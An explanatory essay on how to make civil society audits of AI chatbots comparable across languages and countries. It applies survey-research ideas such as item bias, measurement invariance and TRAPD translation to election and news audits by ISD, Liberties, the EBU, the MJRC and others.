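# Making civil society audits of AI comparable across languages and cultures

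## What these audits are and what it would take to compare them

In a civil society audit, an outside organisation tests an AI system it did not build and publishes the results. The organisation, or audit group, may be a campaign group, a research centre, a broadcaster, a newsroom of fact-checkers or an association of people whom the system affects. It seldom sees the system's code or training data, so it works from what users can see, by putting questions to a chatbot, opening test accounts, or collecting records from users who agree to share them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that qualified third parties inspect the leading AI developers with deep access to non-public information. Civil society groups rarely get such access, so the quality of their evidence depends heavily on what they ask and how they judge the answers.

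Some audits begin with the people affected by a system's decisions. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms together with these communities, published a guide in 2026 to six cases from four countries, spanning nearly a decade. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes how Eticas examined RisCanvi in Catalonia, software that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Eticas relied on the prisoners' rights group Iridia to find the right people to interview and win their trust.

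Other groups question chatbots directly. Shortly before Hungary's election of April 2026, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of political views that exactly matched a party's positions and asked whom to vote for (*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?*, 2026). Fact-checkers at Lakmusz put loaded questions from the same campaign to four chatbots (*Before and after the Hungarian elections*). In the United States, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) collected 2,400 answers about the midterm elections, half in English and half in Spanish, from six chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies disinformation.

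Such audits can produce very different figures even within one country and one language. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no verifiable factual errors in 402 answers to American voters' questions, checked in January and February 2026. In June, ISD's analysts marked 29 per cent of English answers to ordinary voter questions as faulty. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* cites a figure of 90 per cent from Forum AI, an evaluation organisation whose experts include the post's author.

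Much of that spread comes from what each group counted. States United counted omissions separately from errors, and found that ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9 per cent of its answers about races for governor. ISD's 29 per cent included incomplete answers, and would have been 12 per cent without them. Forum AI also counted partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets. The groups also asked different questions and tested different products in different months. At least 79 of States United's 402 answers came from Google after it had replaced its written summaries with lists of links, which can hardly contain factual errors.

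### An audit as a kind of survey

Survey researchers have spent decades studying how to compare answers across languages, and their vocabulary fits AI audits fairly well. The AI system is the respondent, and the prompt, meaning the question or instruction that the audit group types in, is the survey item. Each language or country is a group to be compared with others, and the rater who marks each answer acts as a test scorer. The construct is the property the audit group wants to learn about, such as accuracy on election rules or readiness to refuse harmful requests. Nobody can observe it directly, so auditors have to infer it from the answers. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, gives the example of a model that gets 430 out of 500 questions right. That score describes how the model did on those 500 questions, and it takes further evidence to treat it as a measure of the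 model's ability to reason.

Audits differ from surveys in one way that helps the auditor. Hungarians answer the Hungarian version of a survey and Spaniards the Spanish one, so researchers can never be sure that the two samples are alike in education or age. An auditor can test the same chatbot in both languages, as often as they like, and in a clean session it does not remember the earlier round. But an audit has very few respondents. Liberties tested two systems and ISD six, while a national survey might have a thousand people, and many of the statistical checks that survey researchers rely on need samples of that size.

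Now take the fault rate that an audit group publishes for one system in one country. It is convenient to write it as a sum:

*Y* = *B* + *Q* + *T* + *C* + *R* + *e*

*Y* is the published rate. *B* is the system's behaviour, defined as the fault rate it would show in this country's language on an agreed set of questions, in agreed conditions, under an agreed marking rule. Someone has to agree on these, so even defining *B* raises the question of who controls the evaluation. The other terms are departures from that reference test. *Q* is the effect of choosing harder or easier questions. *T* is the effect of translation, as when a prompt is vaguer in one language than in another. *C* is the effect of test conditions such as the date, the type of account, the user's apparent location and whether the chatbot could search the web. *R* is rater severity, or how readily raters call an answer faulty,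 and *e* is chance. Real effects will not always simply add up, since a severe rater may matter more when the questions are hard, but the sum is good enough to show where a gap can come from.

Suppose a chatbot would give 20 faulty answers per 100 on the reference test in both Country A and Country B. The group in Country A uses the reference questions unchanged and has fairly lenient raters. The group in Country B adds questions about rules that changed last year, translates two or three prompts clumsily, tests with web search turned off, and tells its raters to mark any missing caveat as a fault.

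| Source, in percentage points | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on the reference test | 20 | 20 |
| Question choice | 0 | +6 |
| Translation | 0 | +3 |
| Test conditions | 0 | +4 |
| Rater severity | −3 | +4 |
| Chance | +1 | −1 |
| Published fault rate | 18 | 36 |

None of the 18-point difference comes from the chatbot's behaviour as defined above, but a journalist who read both reports would write that the chatbot fails people in Country B twice as often.

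Chance is the easiest source of error to deal with because it shrinks as the number of answers grows, but it can be large in a small audit. Liberties' researchers ran each combination of system, profile and question type ten times. With an identical prompt, ChatGPT gave the same party, the MSZP, a match of 25–35 per cent in one run and 60–70 per cent in another. If a chatbot named the right party half the time on average, about 98 in 100 series of ten runs would contain between two and eight correct answers. Some of the differences Liberties found are far too large for this variation to matter. Gemini picked Fidesz, then the governing party, as the best fit in all ten runs when the profile's views matched Fidesz's, but picked the opposition party Tisza in only one run out of ten when they matched Tisza's. Other differences are small. ChatGPT mentioned Tisza in two of its ten answers to the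 Tisza profile and one of its ten answers to the Fidesz profile.

### Construct, method and item bias

Collecting more answers does not reduce the remaining terms. He and van de Vijver (2012), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, use "bias" only for systematic distortions, which a researcher would expect to find again if the study were repeated. If the group in Country B collected ten thousand answers instead of a hundred, its estimate would be very precise but still biased. Cross-cultural psychologists classify these distortions by whether they occur in the construct, the instrument as a whole, or a single item (van de Vijver, *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence*).

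Construct bias means that the property itself differs between cultures or overlaps only in part. He and van de Vijver's example is filial piety. Most cultures understand it as respect, care and love for one's parents, while in China it also includes obedience and a practically unlimited duty of support. A questionnaire only about respect and care would miss part of what Chinese respondents mean by the term, and one that covered obedience would ask other respondents about something they do not count as filial piety.

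"Good voting advice" may well be a construct of this sort. Liberties' researchers criticised both chatbots for matching voters to parties on values alone and barely mentioning strategic voting. That criticism is fair in Hungary, where a small party can fall below the 5 per cent threshold and the system strongly favours the largest one. In a country with nearly pure proportional representation, the same answer might be good advice. In terms of the sum, the problem is in *B*, because no single reference test would mean the same thing in both places.

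Even audits from one country can measure different things under the same label, as the two Hungarian audits of ChatGPT show. Liberties tested how well it matched voters' views to parties, and it never put Tisza first for a voter with Tisza's views. Lakmusz tested how it handled misleading campaign claims, and it repeated none of Fidesz's inaccurate claims and made a mistake in only one answer about Tisza's. A chatbot can be poor at the first task and decent at the second, so these results are compatible, though they would seem to conflict if both were labelled "political bias in ChatGPT".

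Method bias comes from the way people run a test, and it tends to push all the scores in a group up or down together. He and van de Vijver cite a study in which African American respondents answered fewer political knowledge questions correctly when the interviewer was European American than when the interviewer was African American. In an audit, *C* and *R* mostly fall under method bias. ISD's analysts ran into it because they could query five of the chatbots automatically through a developer interface but had to type every prompt for Meta's Muse Spark by hand. They warn readers that Muse Spark's results are not directly comparable with the rest. Method bias is the type most likely to go unnoticed, because no single prompt looks odd. He and van de Vijver caution that researchers can mistake it for a real difference between cultures.

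Item bias, also called differential item functioning (DIF), affects one question at a time. He and van de Vijver mention a questionnaire statement about always checking one's car before a long drive, which is of little use to a psychologist studying students in a country where few of them have cars. In an audit, a prompt has item bias if it is harder in one language than in another for systems that are equally good overall. A possible example in ISD's data is the question of whether people can vote by mail in a given state. The chatbots gave complete and accurate answers about 77 per cent of the time in English and 42 per cent in Spanish, a gap of 35 points, compared with an average gap of 16 points across all the voter questions.

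The Spanish wording ("¿Puedo votar por correo?") looks like a plain equivalent of the English, so the chatbots may handle this subject badly in Spanish. If so, the 35-point difference is a finding that the auditor should keep, even though a researcher might drop such an item from a personality test. ISD's analysts also noticed answers in Spanish that confused voting locations with county election offices. That confusion is chatbot behaviour when it appears in an answer, but it would have been item bias if the audit group's own translator had introduced it in the prompt, and the two could look identical from the scores alone.

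Ercikan, Por and Guo, who work on educational testing, group the problems by what has to match: the construct, the versions of the test, and the conditions in which people take it. Some problems take more work to fix than others. An audit group can repair or drop a faulty prompt in an afternoon. To deal with differences in method, groups need to reach an agreement before testing starts. Where the construct differs, He and van de Vijver advise comparing only the part that all the cultures recognise and acknowledging that the comparison is incomplete.

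### Three claims, and what each one requires

Some uses of an audit don't need all of this to go right. People draw at least three kinds of conclusions from results in several countries, and the sum shows why some are much safer to draw than others.

The least demanding comparison is a ranking of systems within each country. Suppose the example included a second chatbot that would be at fault 30 times in 100 on the reference test in both countries. Leaving chance aside, the group in Country A would report 17 per cent for the first chatbot and 27 for the second, and the group in Country B would report 37 and 47. Both groups would get the rates wrong but the 10-point difference right, because *Q*, *T*, *C* and *R* apply to both chatbots and cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other. The groups could also conclude that the same chatbot came last in both countries, but they should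 not compare Country A's 27 per cent with Country B's 47.

The distortions cancel only if they affect all the systems equally, and sometimes they don't. DeepSeek relied on past election cycles in 20 per cent of its English answers in ISD's test, so a question set with many deadlines will lower its score more than its rivals' scores. Muse Spark came last in both English and Spanish, but it was also the only chatbot the analysts tested by hand. Four of the six chatbots scored between 61 and 66 per cent in English on 150 answers each, which gives each score a standard error of around four points. GPT-5.5 scored 89 per cent, and its lead over those four is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the four could easily change in another run.

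A claim about how common a fault is overall is harder to support. Public broadcasters made such a claim when they pooled their journalists' verdicts on AI assistants' news answers from many countries. A pooled rate is meaningful only if the groups use the same definition of a fault and their biases run in different directions, so that they roughly cancel. In the example they don't cancel, since the average of 18 and 36 is 27 and the reference rate is 20. Real audits probably lean the same way too, because groups tend to look where they expect trouble. Averaging over more groups would not remove a bias that most of them share. ISD's team picked its ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and it says the results describe higher-risk settings and are not an estimate for the whole country.

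The most demanding claim is that one system serves speakers of one language worse than speakers of another. To make this claim, the auditor subtracts one country's or language's score from another's, and every difference in *Q*, *T*, *C* and *R* stays in the result. Psychometricians call the condition that would justify this comparison measurement invariance, and distinguish several levels of it. The claim needs one of the strict levels, at which equal behaviour gives equal expected scores in both languages.

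ISD's comparison of English with Spanish comes closer to this than most. The same team asked the same questions about the same states in both languages in the same month, and marked both sets of answers against the same reference material. Analysts then re-read, side by side, all 300 answers to the 25 questions on which the two languages diverged most, to see whether the answers or the marking had differed. In English, 71 per cent of answers were complete and accurate, compared with 55 per cent in Spanish. With 900 answers in each language, chance can explain only a few of those 16 points. Translation is the factor that the design controls least.

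Even so, the size of the gap depends on what the audit measures. Outdated or wrong answers made up 12 per cent of answers in English and 18 per cent in Spanish, so a group that counted only those would have reported a gap of 6 points. The other 10 points came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed. When prompts contained a false or misleading claim about elections, the chatbots rebutted it in 91 per cent of English answers and 89 per cent of Spanish ones, a gap of only 2 points.

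ISD's team also had an advantage that an audit group comparing countries will lack, because a question about absentee ballots in Minnesota has the same right answer in every language. Across countries, the questions themselves may have no counterpart, as with one about Hungarian party lists. The facts also differ in how recently they were revised and how much official material about them is online, so a lower score in one country may reflect facts that are harder to get right as much as worse service to the people who live there.

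## Shared questions and local questions

When a question has no counterpart in another country, audit groups that want comparable results can drop it, or each group can ask its own questions and argue that they all test the same thing. Survey researchers face this choice with every international questionnaire, and many do some of both.

### Same question or same purpose

*Questionnaire Design* (Harkness, Bilgen and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, calls the first approach "ask the same questions and translate". Researchers write one source questionnaire and each country's team translates it. This worked well when the European Social Survey asked people whether they belonged to a religion or denomination. It was the wrong approach for a question about difficulty walking several blocks, because neighbourhoods in some of the countries aren't arranged in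 blocks.

In the second approach, each team asks the questions that are most informative in its own country, on the assumption that all the answers reflect the same construct. Harkness and colleagues give the example of intelligence, where one could ask whether a person is quick-witted, gives considered responses, knows whom to turn to for help, or finds solutions to urgent problems. Each might be the best question for some population, and a faithful translation of the question about being quick-witted could miss what people elsewhere mean by "intelligent".

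Identical questions let researchers compare countries item by item and run the most demanding statistical checks, but a question that has to work everywhere tends to become general. *Advantages and Constraints on Different Approaches to Question Design*, an appendix to the same guidelines, warns that such questions can lose local relevance and fine detail. Different questions keep the relevance, but they make item-by-item comparison hard to justify, and comparison then depends on assuming that the questions measure a common construct. This may be why surveys made up mostly of different questions are, as Harkness and colleagues report, hard to find. The appendix also mentions an advantage of different questions that should be useful to a loose coalition of audit groups, which is that a group that joins late can write questions that suit its own country instead of accepting a list that others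 have already finished.

Most large survey programmes mix shared and local questions. Arab Barometer (2024) has shared sections on the economy, migration, religion and other subjects, and a separate section of country-specific questions. Afrobarometer's *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2022) describes a network of about 35 national partners that use one standard questionnaire of "identical or functionally equivalent items". This means that an item may be replaced by a different one that serves the same function. The World Values Survey of 2005–2009 was stricter. Its executive committee had to approve any alteration, and a country could omit at most 12 questions.

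In the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, national teams add a common module to their own post-election surveys, and CSES (2026) instructs them to administer it exactly as written. The European Values Study and the World Values Survey are separate projects, but they share a core of questions, and EVS/WVS (2024) combines the answers in a joint dataset.

An inserted module probably suits audit groups best. A group with the money and a reason to test voting advice in Hungarian will not give up its own questions, but it may agree to add twenty or thirty that other groups also ask.

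A single question can also have a shared part and a local part. Every country can ask for a person's highest level of education, but the possible answers depend on its school system. The European Social Survey's *Source Questionnaire Development* explains that national teams adapt the answer categories for items such as education, income and religion, and that the survey then maps them onto a common standard. An audit could do something similar with "What is the deadline for registering to vote?" Each group would supply the correct answer for its own country and rate the AI's answer on a common scale. The question would have the same purpose everywhere, though it might be harder in some countries than in others.

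### Thirty questions for 22 broadcasters

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest trials of a shared core of questions on AI systems, with 22 participants working in 18 countries and 14 languages. Public broadcasters are not strictly civil society groups, and as publishers they have a stake in how AI assistants treat their articles. But they were testing systems they had not built, and they faced the same coordination problem as civil society auditors.

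Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 "core" questions about the news. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions and the other four asked them in English. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, and an inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Finland's Yle took part in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of ratings. The journalists rated 2,709 of a possible 2,760 answers.

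They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 and missing context at 14. An answer with no direct link to a source counted as a sourcing failure, so some of the 45 per cent may have been factually correct. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 for Copilot, 36 for ChatGPT and 30 for Perplexity. All the broadcasters asked all four assistants the same questions, so this ranking is much more reliable than any ranking of countries from the same data.

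To choose the core questions, the organisers started with a long list of the most common searches by BBC audiences and added data from the EBU. They kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could use. They did not consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants.

This method produced realistic questions that every broadcaster could ask, but stories covered by newsrooms in Georgia, Portugal and Canada alike are nearly always world news. The assistants had to explain who the Pope was, how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs and why Justin Trudeau had resigned. The 45 per cent therefore measures how they handled world news in 14 languages, and may be a poor guide to how they answer a Lithuanian's question about the Lithuanian budget. Coordinating so many newsrooms also meant settling the list well in advance, so fewer of the stories were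 still developing on the day of the test. Assistants tend to do badly on developing stories, so the early deadline probably made the overall result look somewhat better.

The choice of questions greatly affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48 per cent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. With the same assistants and the same journalists, the broadcasters would have reported a rate of about 44 per cent if they had asked only the six questions with the worst results, and about 15 per cent if they had asked only the six with the best. A shared list of questions makes this effect roughly the same for everyone, though it does not remove it from the overall figure.

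Broadcasters could also add "custom" questions about local and national issues. Some did, in varying numbers, producing 353 rated answers in total. The EBU used some of these as examples and left each broadcaster to analyse its own, but kept them out of the main statistics so that every set of answers would rest on broadly the same questions. Including them all would have tilted the results towards Britain and the topics the BBC chose, because at least 117 of the 353, a third of the total, must have come from the BBC. Its sample contained 237 answers, including those to custom questions, and at most 120 of them were to core questions.

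One of the study's headline figures does include answers to custom questions. The share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's sample fell from 51 per cent in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37 per cent in this one, which counts the custom questions to get a larger sample. The drop is too big to be chance, but some of it may have come from easier questions. The questions had changed between the two rounds, and the core questions in the second were less likely to concern developing stories. Comparing a broadcaster's results over time therefore has much the same problem as comparing broadcasters in different countries.

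The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. When it called for rules on AI and news at a UN event in Geneva that July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test and had moved to GPT-5 when the report came out, so the percentages describe products that people no longer use. The method and the variation in the results are still worth studying.

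### From 26 to 67 per cent

The broadcaster with the best results found significant issues in 26 per cent of its answers and the one with the worst in 67 per cent. Each set contained about 118 answers, so some of that difference is bound to be luck. If every set had the same true rate of 45 per cent and the answers were independent, the standard error of one set's result would be

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 118) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

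If the 23 sets differed only by chance, the highest and lowest results would typically be a little under four standard errors apart. That is a range of about 18 points, from roughly 36 to 54 per cent, but the actual range was 41 points.

But the answers were not really independent, because four assistants answering the same question in the same language may rely on the same few articles and make the same mistake. If all four answers to a question were always good or bad together, each set would hold only about 30 independent observations, and chance could stretch the range to roughly 27–63 per cent, which is not far from what the broadcasters found. This extreme case can't be right, since Gemini's answers had significant issues about twice as often as the others', but it shows that the first calculation understates how much of the spread could be due to chance.

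The same calculation, again treating answers as independent, gives rough ranges for other kinds of fault. Each figure is the percentage of answers that had a significant issue, except in the last row, which covers only answers containing a direct quote.

| Type of issue | Overall | Lowest set | Highest set | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45 | 26 | 67 | 36–54 |
| Sourcing | 31 | 14 | 51 | 23–39 |
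| Accuracy, including quotes | 20 | 8 | 40 | 13–27 |
| Context | 14 | 4 | 24 | 8–20 |
| Accuracy of direct quotes | 12 | 2 | 25 | 3–21 |

In the last row, one broadcaster found significant issues with 2 per cent of answers that contained quotes and another with 25 per cent. Only about 46 answers per set contained quotes, so luck, rather than a difference in quality, could produce most of that range. The differences in accuracy and sourcing are harder to attribute to luck.

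Something other than chance was probably at work, but we can't identify the cause from this study. The EBU says it designed the research to find out how common the problems were overall, not to compare countries or languages. The sets differ in language, news organisation and journalists, and usually in country. The EBU's list of possible causes includes how many sources exist in a language, how well the assistants handle it, how strong a broadcaster's online presence is and how its website is set up. It also accepts that journalists may have applied the scale differently, despite shared briefings and worked examples.

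Even the prompts for the shared questions differed, because each broadcaster began every question with a request naming itself, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", to see how the assistants treated its own journalism. This request may be much easier to follow when the broadcaster has a large website that search engines index well. Georgia's broadcaster, GPB, noticed that few assistants consistently used its site even when told to, and that most fell back on English-language summaries. Gemini often credited a broadcaster by name without linking to anything it had published, and the EBU suspects that the request may have prompted this. The local difference in the prompts therefore affected sourcing, the largest category of fault. For a comparison of countries, it would have been better to leave the request out, or to run the core questions both with and without it.

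The design included some of the contrasts that such a comparison needs. ARD and ZDF both tested in German in Germany, while SRF tested in German in Switzerland. Deutsche Welle tested in English from Germany, and Yle worked in two languages within one organisation. If ARD and ZDF had very different results, for instance, neither language nor country could be the reason. But the difference between two sets of 118 answers has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so only gaps of 13 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Each broadcaster would need to collect several times as many answers to detect much smaller gaps.

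One language comparison in the report doesn't depend on how strictly each journalist judged the answers. The researchers searched the answers for web links, which a computer can do the same way in every language, and found that answers in English were significantly more likely to include at least one direct source. Differences between the broadcasters' websites can still affect that result.

ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. The EBU presents this as different "facts" for different users, but the answers came from different assistants, so the discrepancy may have nothing to do with where the question was asked. The same question can also call for somewhat different answers in different places. It would be reasonable for an assistant to tell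 Belgians more about the EU, as long as it did not get the overall picture wrong.

The EBU's press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), was less careful than the report. Its headline gives the figure of 45 per cent and adds "regardless of language or territory". Every broadcaster did find plenty of faults, with the lowest rate at 26 per cent, but the phrase is misleading if readers take it to mean that the rate was about the same everywhere.

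### Thirty topics in 15 countries

The Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC), an independent research organisation, used almost entirely local questions. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested eight free chatbots during 2025 on politically sensitive topics in 15 countries. They chose the topics separately for each country, which gave 30 country-topic pairs. The topics were the National Health Service (NHS) and immigration for Britain; the caste system and "bulldozer justice", the demolition of homes as a law-and-order tactic, for India; and constitutional reform and the possibility of a female emperor for Japan.

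For each pair, a local or subject expert wrote or checked a one-paragraph reference description. Other experts prompted the chatbots in English and in local languages, and scored the answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. The overall score is the average of the four. Local experts thus decided what an informed answer should contain, which the EBU's core questions allowed only to a limited degree. The scores came with notes on what the chatbots had left out. On Romania's health system, the chatbots described low spending and staff shortages fairly well but largely skipped the hospital fires and infection scandals that dominate the domestic debate. A list of world news questions would probably not have revealed that omission.

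The trouble starts when Dragomir and colleagues compare countries. The United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt all had overall averages above 4.10, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico were at or just below 3.88. The study treats this as a difference in how well chatbots serve each country, and links it to how much English-language and institutional material about the country exists. That may be true, but no topic appeared in more than one country, so each average mixes the country with its topics:

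country average = general average + country effect + effect of that country's topics

Suppose the overall average was 4.0 and Indonesia's was 3.88. Indonesia's two topics were West Papua, the site of a long conflict over self-determination, and "Jokowi clinging to power", about former president Joko Widodo. Chatbots might serve Indonesia 0.12 points worse than other countries on topics of ordinary difficulty. They might serve it just as well, but these two topics are 0.12 points harder than most. Or they might serve it 0.1 points better than average, but its topics are 0.22 points harder. All three explanations would produce the same score, and collecting more answers on the same topics would not help to choose between them.

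One pair of topics, for Egypt and Saudi Arabia, shared the label "elections and power dynamics", but the tasks were rather different. For Egypt, the chatbots had to describe tightly controlled multiparty elections and the 2019 constitutional amendments. For Saudi Arabia, they had to explain a monarchy with consultative assemblies.

Grouping topics does not give a reliable estimate of their difficulty, because the effects of topic and country are hard to separate. Social policy topics averaged about 4.13, and topics to do with historical memory and corruption about 3.98. But the social policy topics were Romania's health system and drug use, Britain's NHS, and equity in Brazil. Britain and Brazil were among the highest-scoring countries, which may have raised the group's average, though their high scores may also be due to the topics they were tested on.

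The results also fit the study's geographical explanation less neatly than its conclusion implies. Dragomir and colleagues conclude that chatbots serve Indonesia, Argentina and Peru less well than Britain, Japan, Canada and Spain. Yet Brazil and Egypt had the highest factuality scores, at 4.38, Brazil also had the highest balance score, and France shared the second-lowest balance score with India. They give a better explanation for Egypt's result, which is that human rights groups and foreign media have documented the persecution of LGBTQ+ people there for decades. That explanation is specific to the topic, so Egypt's average might have been lower if the study had used a less well-documented one.

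The comparison between chatbots does not have this problem, because all eight were tested on the same 30 pairs. Grok averaged 4.59 and Gemini 4.35, while DeepSeek got 3.78 and Meta AI 3.63. Gemini came second here but last by a wide margin in the EBU's test. The two results are compatible because sourcing, which the MJRC did not score, accounted for most of Gemini's poor showing in the EBU's test. On factual accuracy, excluding quotes, the broadcasters' journalists found significant issues in 14 per cent of Gemini's answers and in 16 to 20 per cent of the other three assistants'.

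A few common topics would have improved the study a good deal. Britain and Romania already shared the topic of health systems, and experts in the other 13 countries could have written a paragraph on theirs. Countries that hold elections could also have covered how they work. These topics would be functionally equivalent rather than identical questions, so some differences in difficulty would remain. But the study would no longer compare one country's average on its health service with another's on an armed conflict, and it could keep the local topics for what they reveal about each country.

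### Local posts and translated search terms

Some audits would lose what they are meant to study if they used shared questions. For example, an English sentence expressing a stereotype about men and women may sound foreign or pointless in translation. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, November 2026) used 12,000 Reddit posts, 3,000 each in English, Spanish, French and German. The audit translated only the search terms, such as words for groups of people and for traits like "caring" or "aggressive", and left the posts as people had written them. Three native speakers judged each candidate post, and Sun kept only those that all three assigned to the same kind of stereotype.

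Sun blanked out the words that identified a group and asked six models to choose between a stereotypical and a non-stereotypical way of filling the gap. In Spanish, a single blank could give the answer away, because *ingeniera* can only refer to a woman. Sun therefore removed both the subject and the occupation, and made the model choose between "he" with the masculine noun and "she" with the feminine one. Each model answered every item ten times. If *X* is the number of stereotypical choices, the item's score is

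|*X* − 5| ÷ 5

A five–five split scores 0, an eight–two split scores 0.6, and ten choices of the same kind score 1, whether they are all stereotypical or all non-stereotypical. The score therefore measures how one-sided the choices are, but not which side the model favours. Making the ten choices by coin toss would give an average score of about 0.25.

English had the lowest average, at 0.250, followed by French at 0.284, Spanish at 0.315 and German at 0.319. The posts differ in topic as well as language, and they come from communities with their own members, moderators and habits of speech, so Sun does not conclude from these averages that models are more even-handed in English.

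Two further comparisons in the audit suggest that this caution is justified. Half of the English posts came from Canadian communities and half from Australian ones. The Canadian posts averaged 0.220 and the Australian posts 0.279, a gap of 0.059 within a single language, which is nearly as large as the 0.065 gap between English and Spanish. If Sun had collected English posts only from Australia, English would have scored almost the same as French. With only Canadian posts, English would have looked much better than every other language.

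The other comparison is between negative and positive stereotypes, which scored 0.293 and 0.200 in English posts about gender. That difference is larger than the one between any two languages' averages. Sun made half of these English posts negative and half positive, but set no quota for the other languages. If nearly all the Spanish posts about gender were negative, and negative stereotypes raised scores as much in Spanish as in English, the mix alone could account for almost three quarters of the 0.063 gap between the two languages on gender.

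Sun still learns things from the local posts that would be lost in an average over all of them. Spanish had the highest scores for gender and German for race and religion, although their overall averages were almost equal. Someone planning to use one of these models to screen job applications in Spanish would have reason to look closely at how it treats men and women. They would need to read actual answers, because the score doesn't show the direction of the bias and the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were already old.

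Audit groups that want to keep their material local could copy the split between Canada and Australia. Two groups that share a language, such as groups in Mexico and Spain, could each collect their own prompts and run them on the same system. The gap between their results would roughly show how much changing the local material can change a score when the language stays the same. If the gap between two languages is no bigger than that, there is little reason to attribute it to language.

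## Translating the questions and checking the translation

Groups that share a question can compare the answers only if the question means the same thing in every translation. Large surveys try to ensure this with a team procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). The European Values Study used it in 2017 and outlines it in *The TRAPD method for survey translation*. Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) use the European Social Survey (ESS) as the model for their guidelines on translating questionnaires. According to its *Translation* page, the ESS writes its questions in British English, and each national team translates them into every language that at least 5 per cent of the population speak as a first language.

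### One prompt through the five steps

*ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) sets out the procedure for the national teams, and an audit group could follow it almost unchanged. Suppose a group in France wants to give several chatbots a shared prompt: "I moved last month. Can I still register to vote?"

Two translators first work on it separately. The ESS wants both to be native speakers who live in the country, and at least one to be an experienced professional. One writes *J'ai déménagé le mois dernier. Puis-je encore m'enregistrer pour voter ?* The other writes *J'ai déménagé le mois dernier. Est-ce que je peux encore m'inscrire sur les listes électorales ?*

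The translators then meet a reviewer, who knows both languages and understands how the test works, and the three go through every question. They discuss questions even when the drafts agree, because two translators can choose the same poor wording. Here they would probably replace *m'enregistrer*, which copies the English "register", with *m'inscrire*, the verb French voters use. *Puis-je* is correct but more formal than what most people type into a chatbot.

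The reviewer might also notice that the English doesn't say whether the person moved to another street or another town. The French is just as vague, so the translators should leave it that way. If they added "to another town", the chatbot would get an easier question in French than in English. Dorer mentions an ESS team that did something similar with a question on household income. The team added a list of things to count, such as child benefit and rent, which wasn't in the English version.

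An adjudicator, who has to know the subject and the study's design as well as the languages, settles whatever the others can't. For example, one translator might object that *listes électorales* is the official term and could lead a chatbot straight to the right government page, an advantage the English wording doesn't offer. The adjudicator would weigh that against how French people ordinarily ask the question.

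Survey teams pretest a questionnaire by trying it on respondents. An audit group can do the same by asking a handful of French voters what they take the prompt to mean and how they would type it themselves. If most of them would write *m'inscrire pour voter*, which is ordinary French and contains no official term, the group can adopt that wording, which resolves the translator's objection. The group can also run the prompt a few times on a chatbot and read the answers. If voters understand the prompt but the chatbot misinterprets it, the misinterpretation is a finding, and rewording the prompt until the answers improved would remove the faults the group had set out to count.

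The last step is documentation, in which the group records both drafts, the final wording and the reasons for it. Dorer wants such records so that adjudicators can see what the others rejected, later rounds can keep the same wording, and analysts know about unavoidable differences. An audit group can also use the rejected drafts later to test how much the wording matters.

Dorer estimates that a thorough review covers four or five questions an hour, so thirty shared prompts would take 6 to 7.5 hours in each language. In the European Social Survey (ESS), an outside firm, cApStAn, then checks a sample of the questions, and a team at Universitat Pompeu Fabra looks for types of error that were common in earlier rounds. The ESS (2024) gave national teams from December 2024 to August 2025 to do all this for its twelfth round. An audit has far fewer questions and could finish these steps in weeks,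 which matters because chatbots can change a good deal in nine months.

Since its fifth round, the European Social Survey has also made "advance translations" of draft questions to make the source text easier to translate. A trial French translation of the prompt might have shown that "moved" was vague while there was still time to change the English.

### What back-translation misses

Back-translation is an older method in which one translator puts the questions into the new language and a second, who hasn't seen the original, translates them back into English. The researchers then compare the two English texts. This is attractive to a coordinator who has to approve translations in languages they can't read.

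Back-translation can miss the errors in a word-for-word translation because the literal wording turns back into the original English. One European Social Survey question asked whether people had ever misused or altered "a card or document" to claim something they weren't entitled to. Some teams translated "card" as *Karte* or *caart*, and independent assessors found that these words made no sense in the sentence. A back-translator would very likely have turned *Karte* into "card" again, and the two English texts would have matched. *M'enregistrer pour voter* would also pass, because it comes back as "register to vote". *M'inscrire sur les listes électorales* is better French, but it might come back as "put my name on the electoral rolls" and be flagged as an error.

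Back-translation catches simple mistakes. One ESS team misread "wealthy" as "healthy" and translated the wrong word. When teams from other countries with the same language compared their versions with it, they copied the mistake. A back-translator would have exposed it at once.

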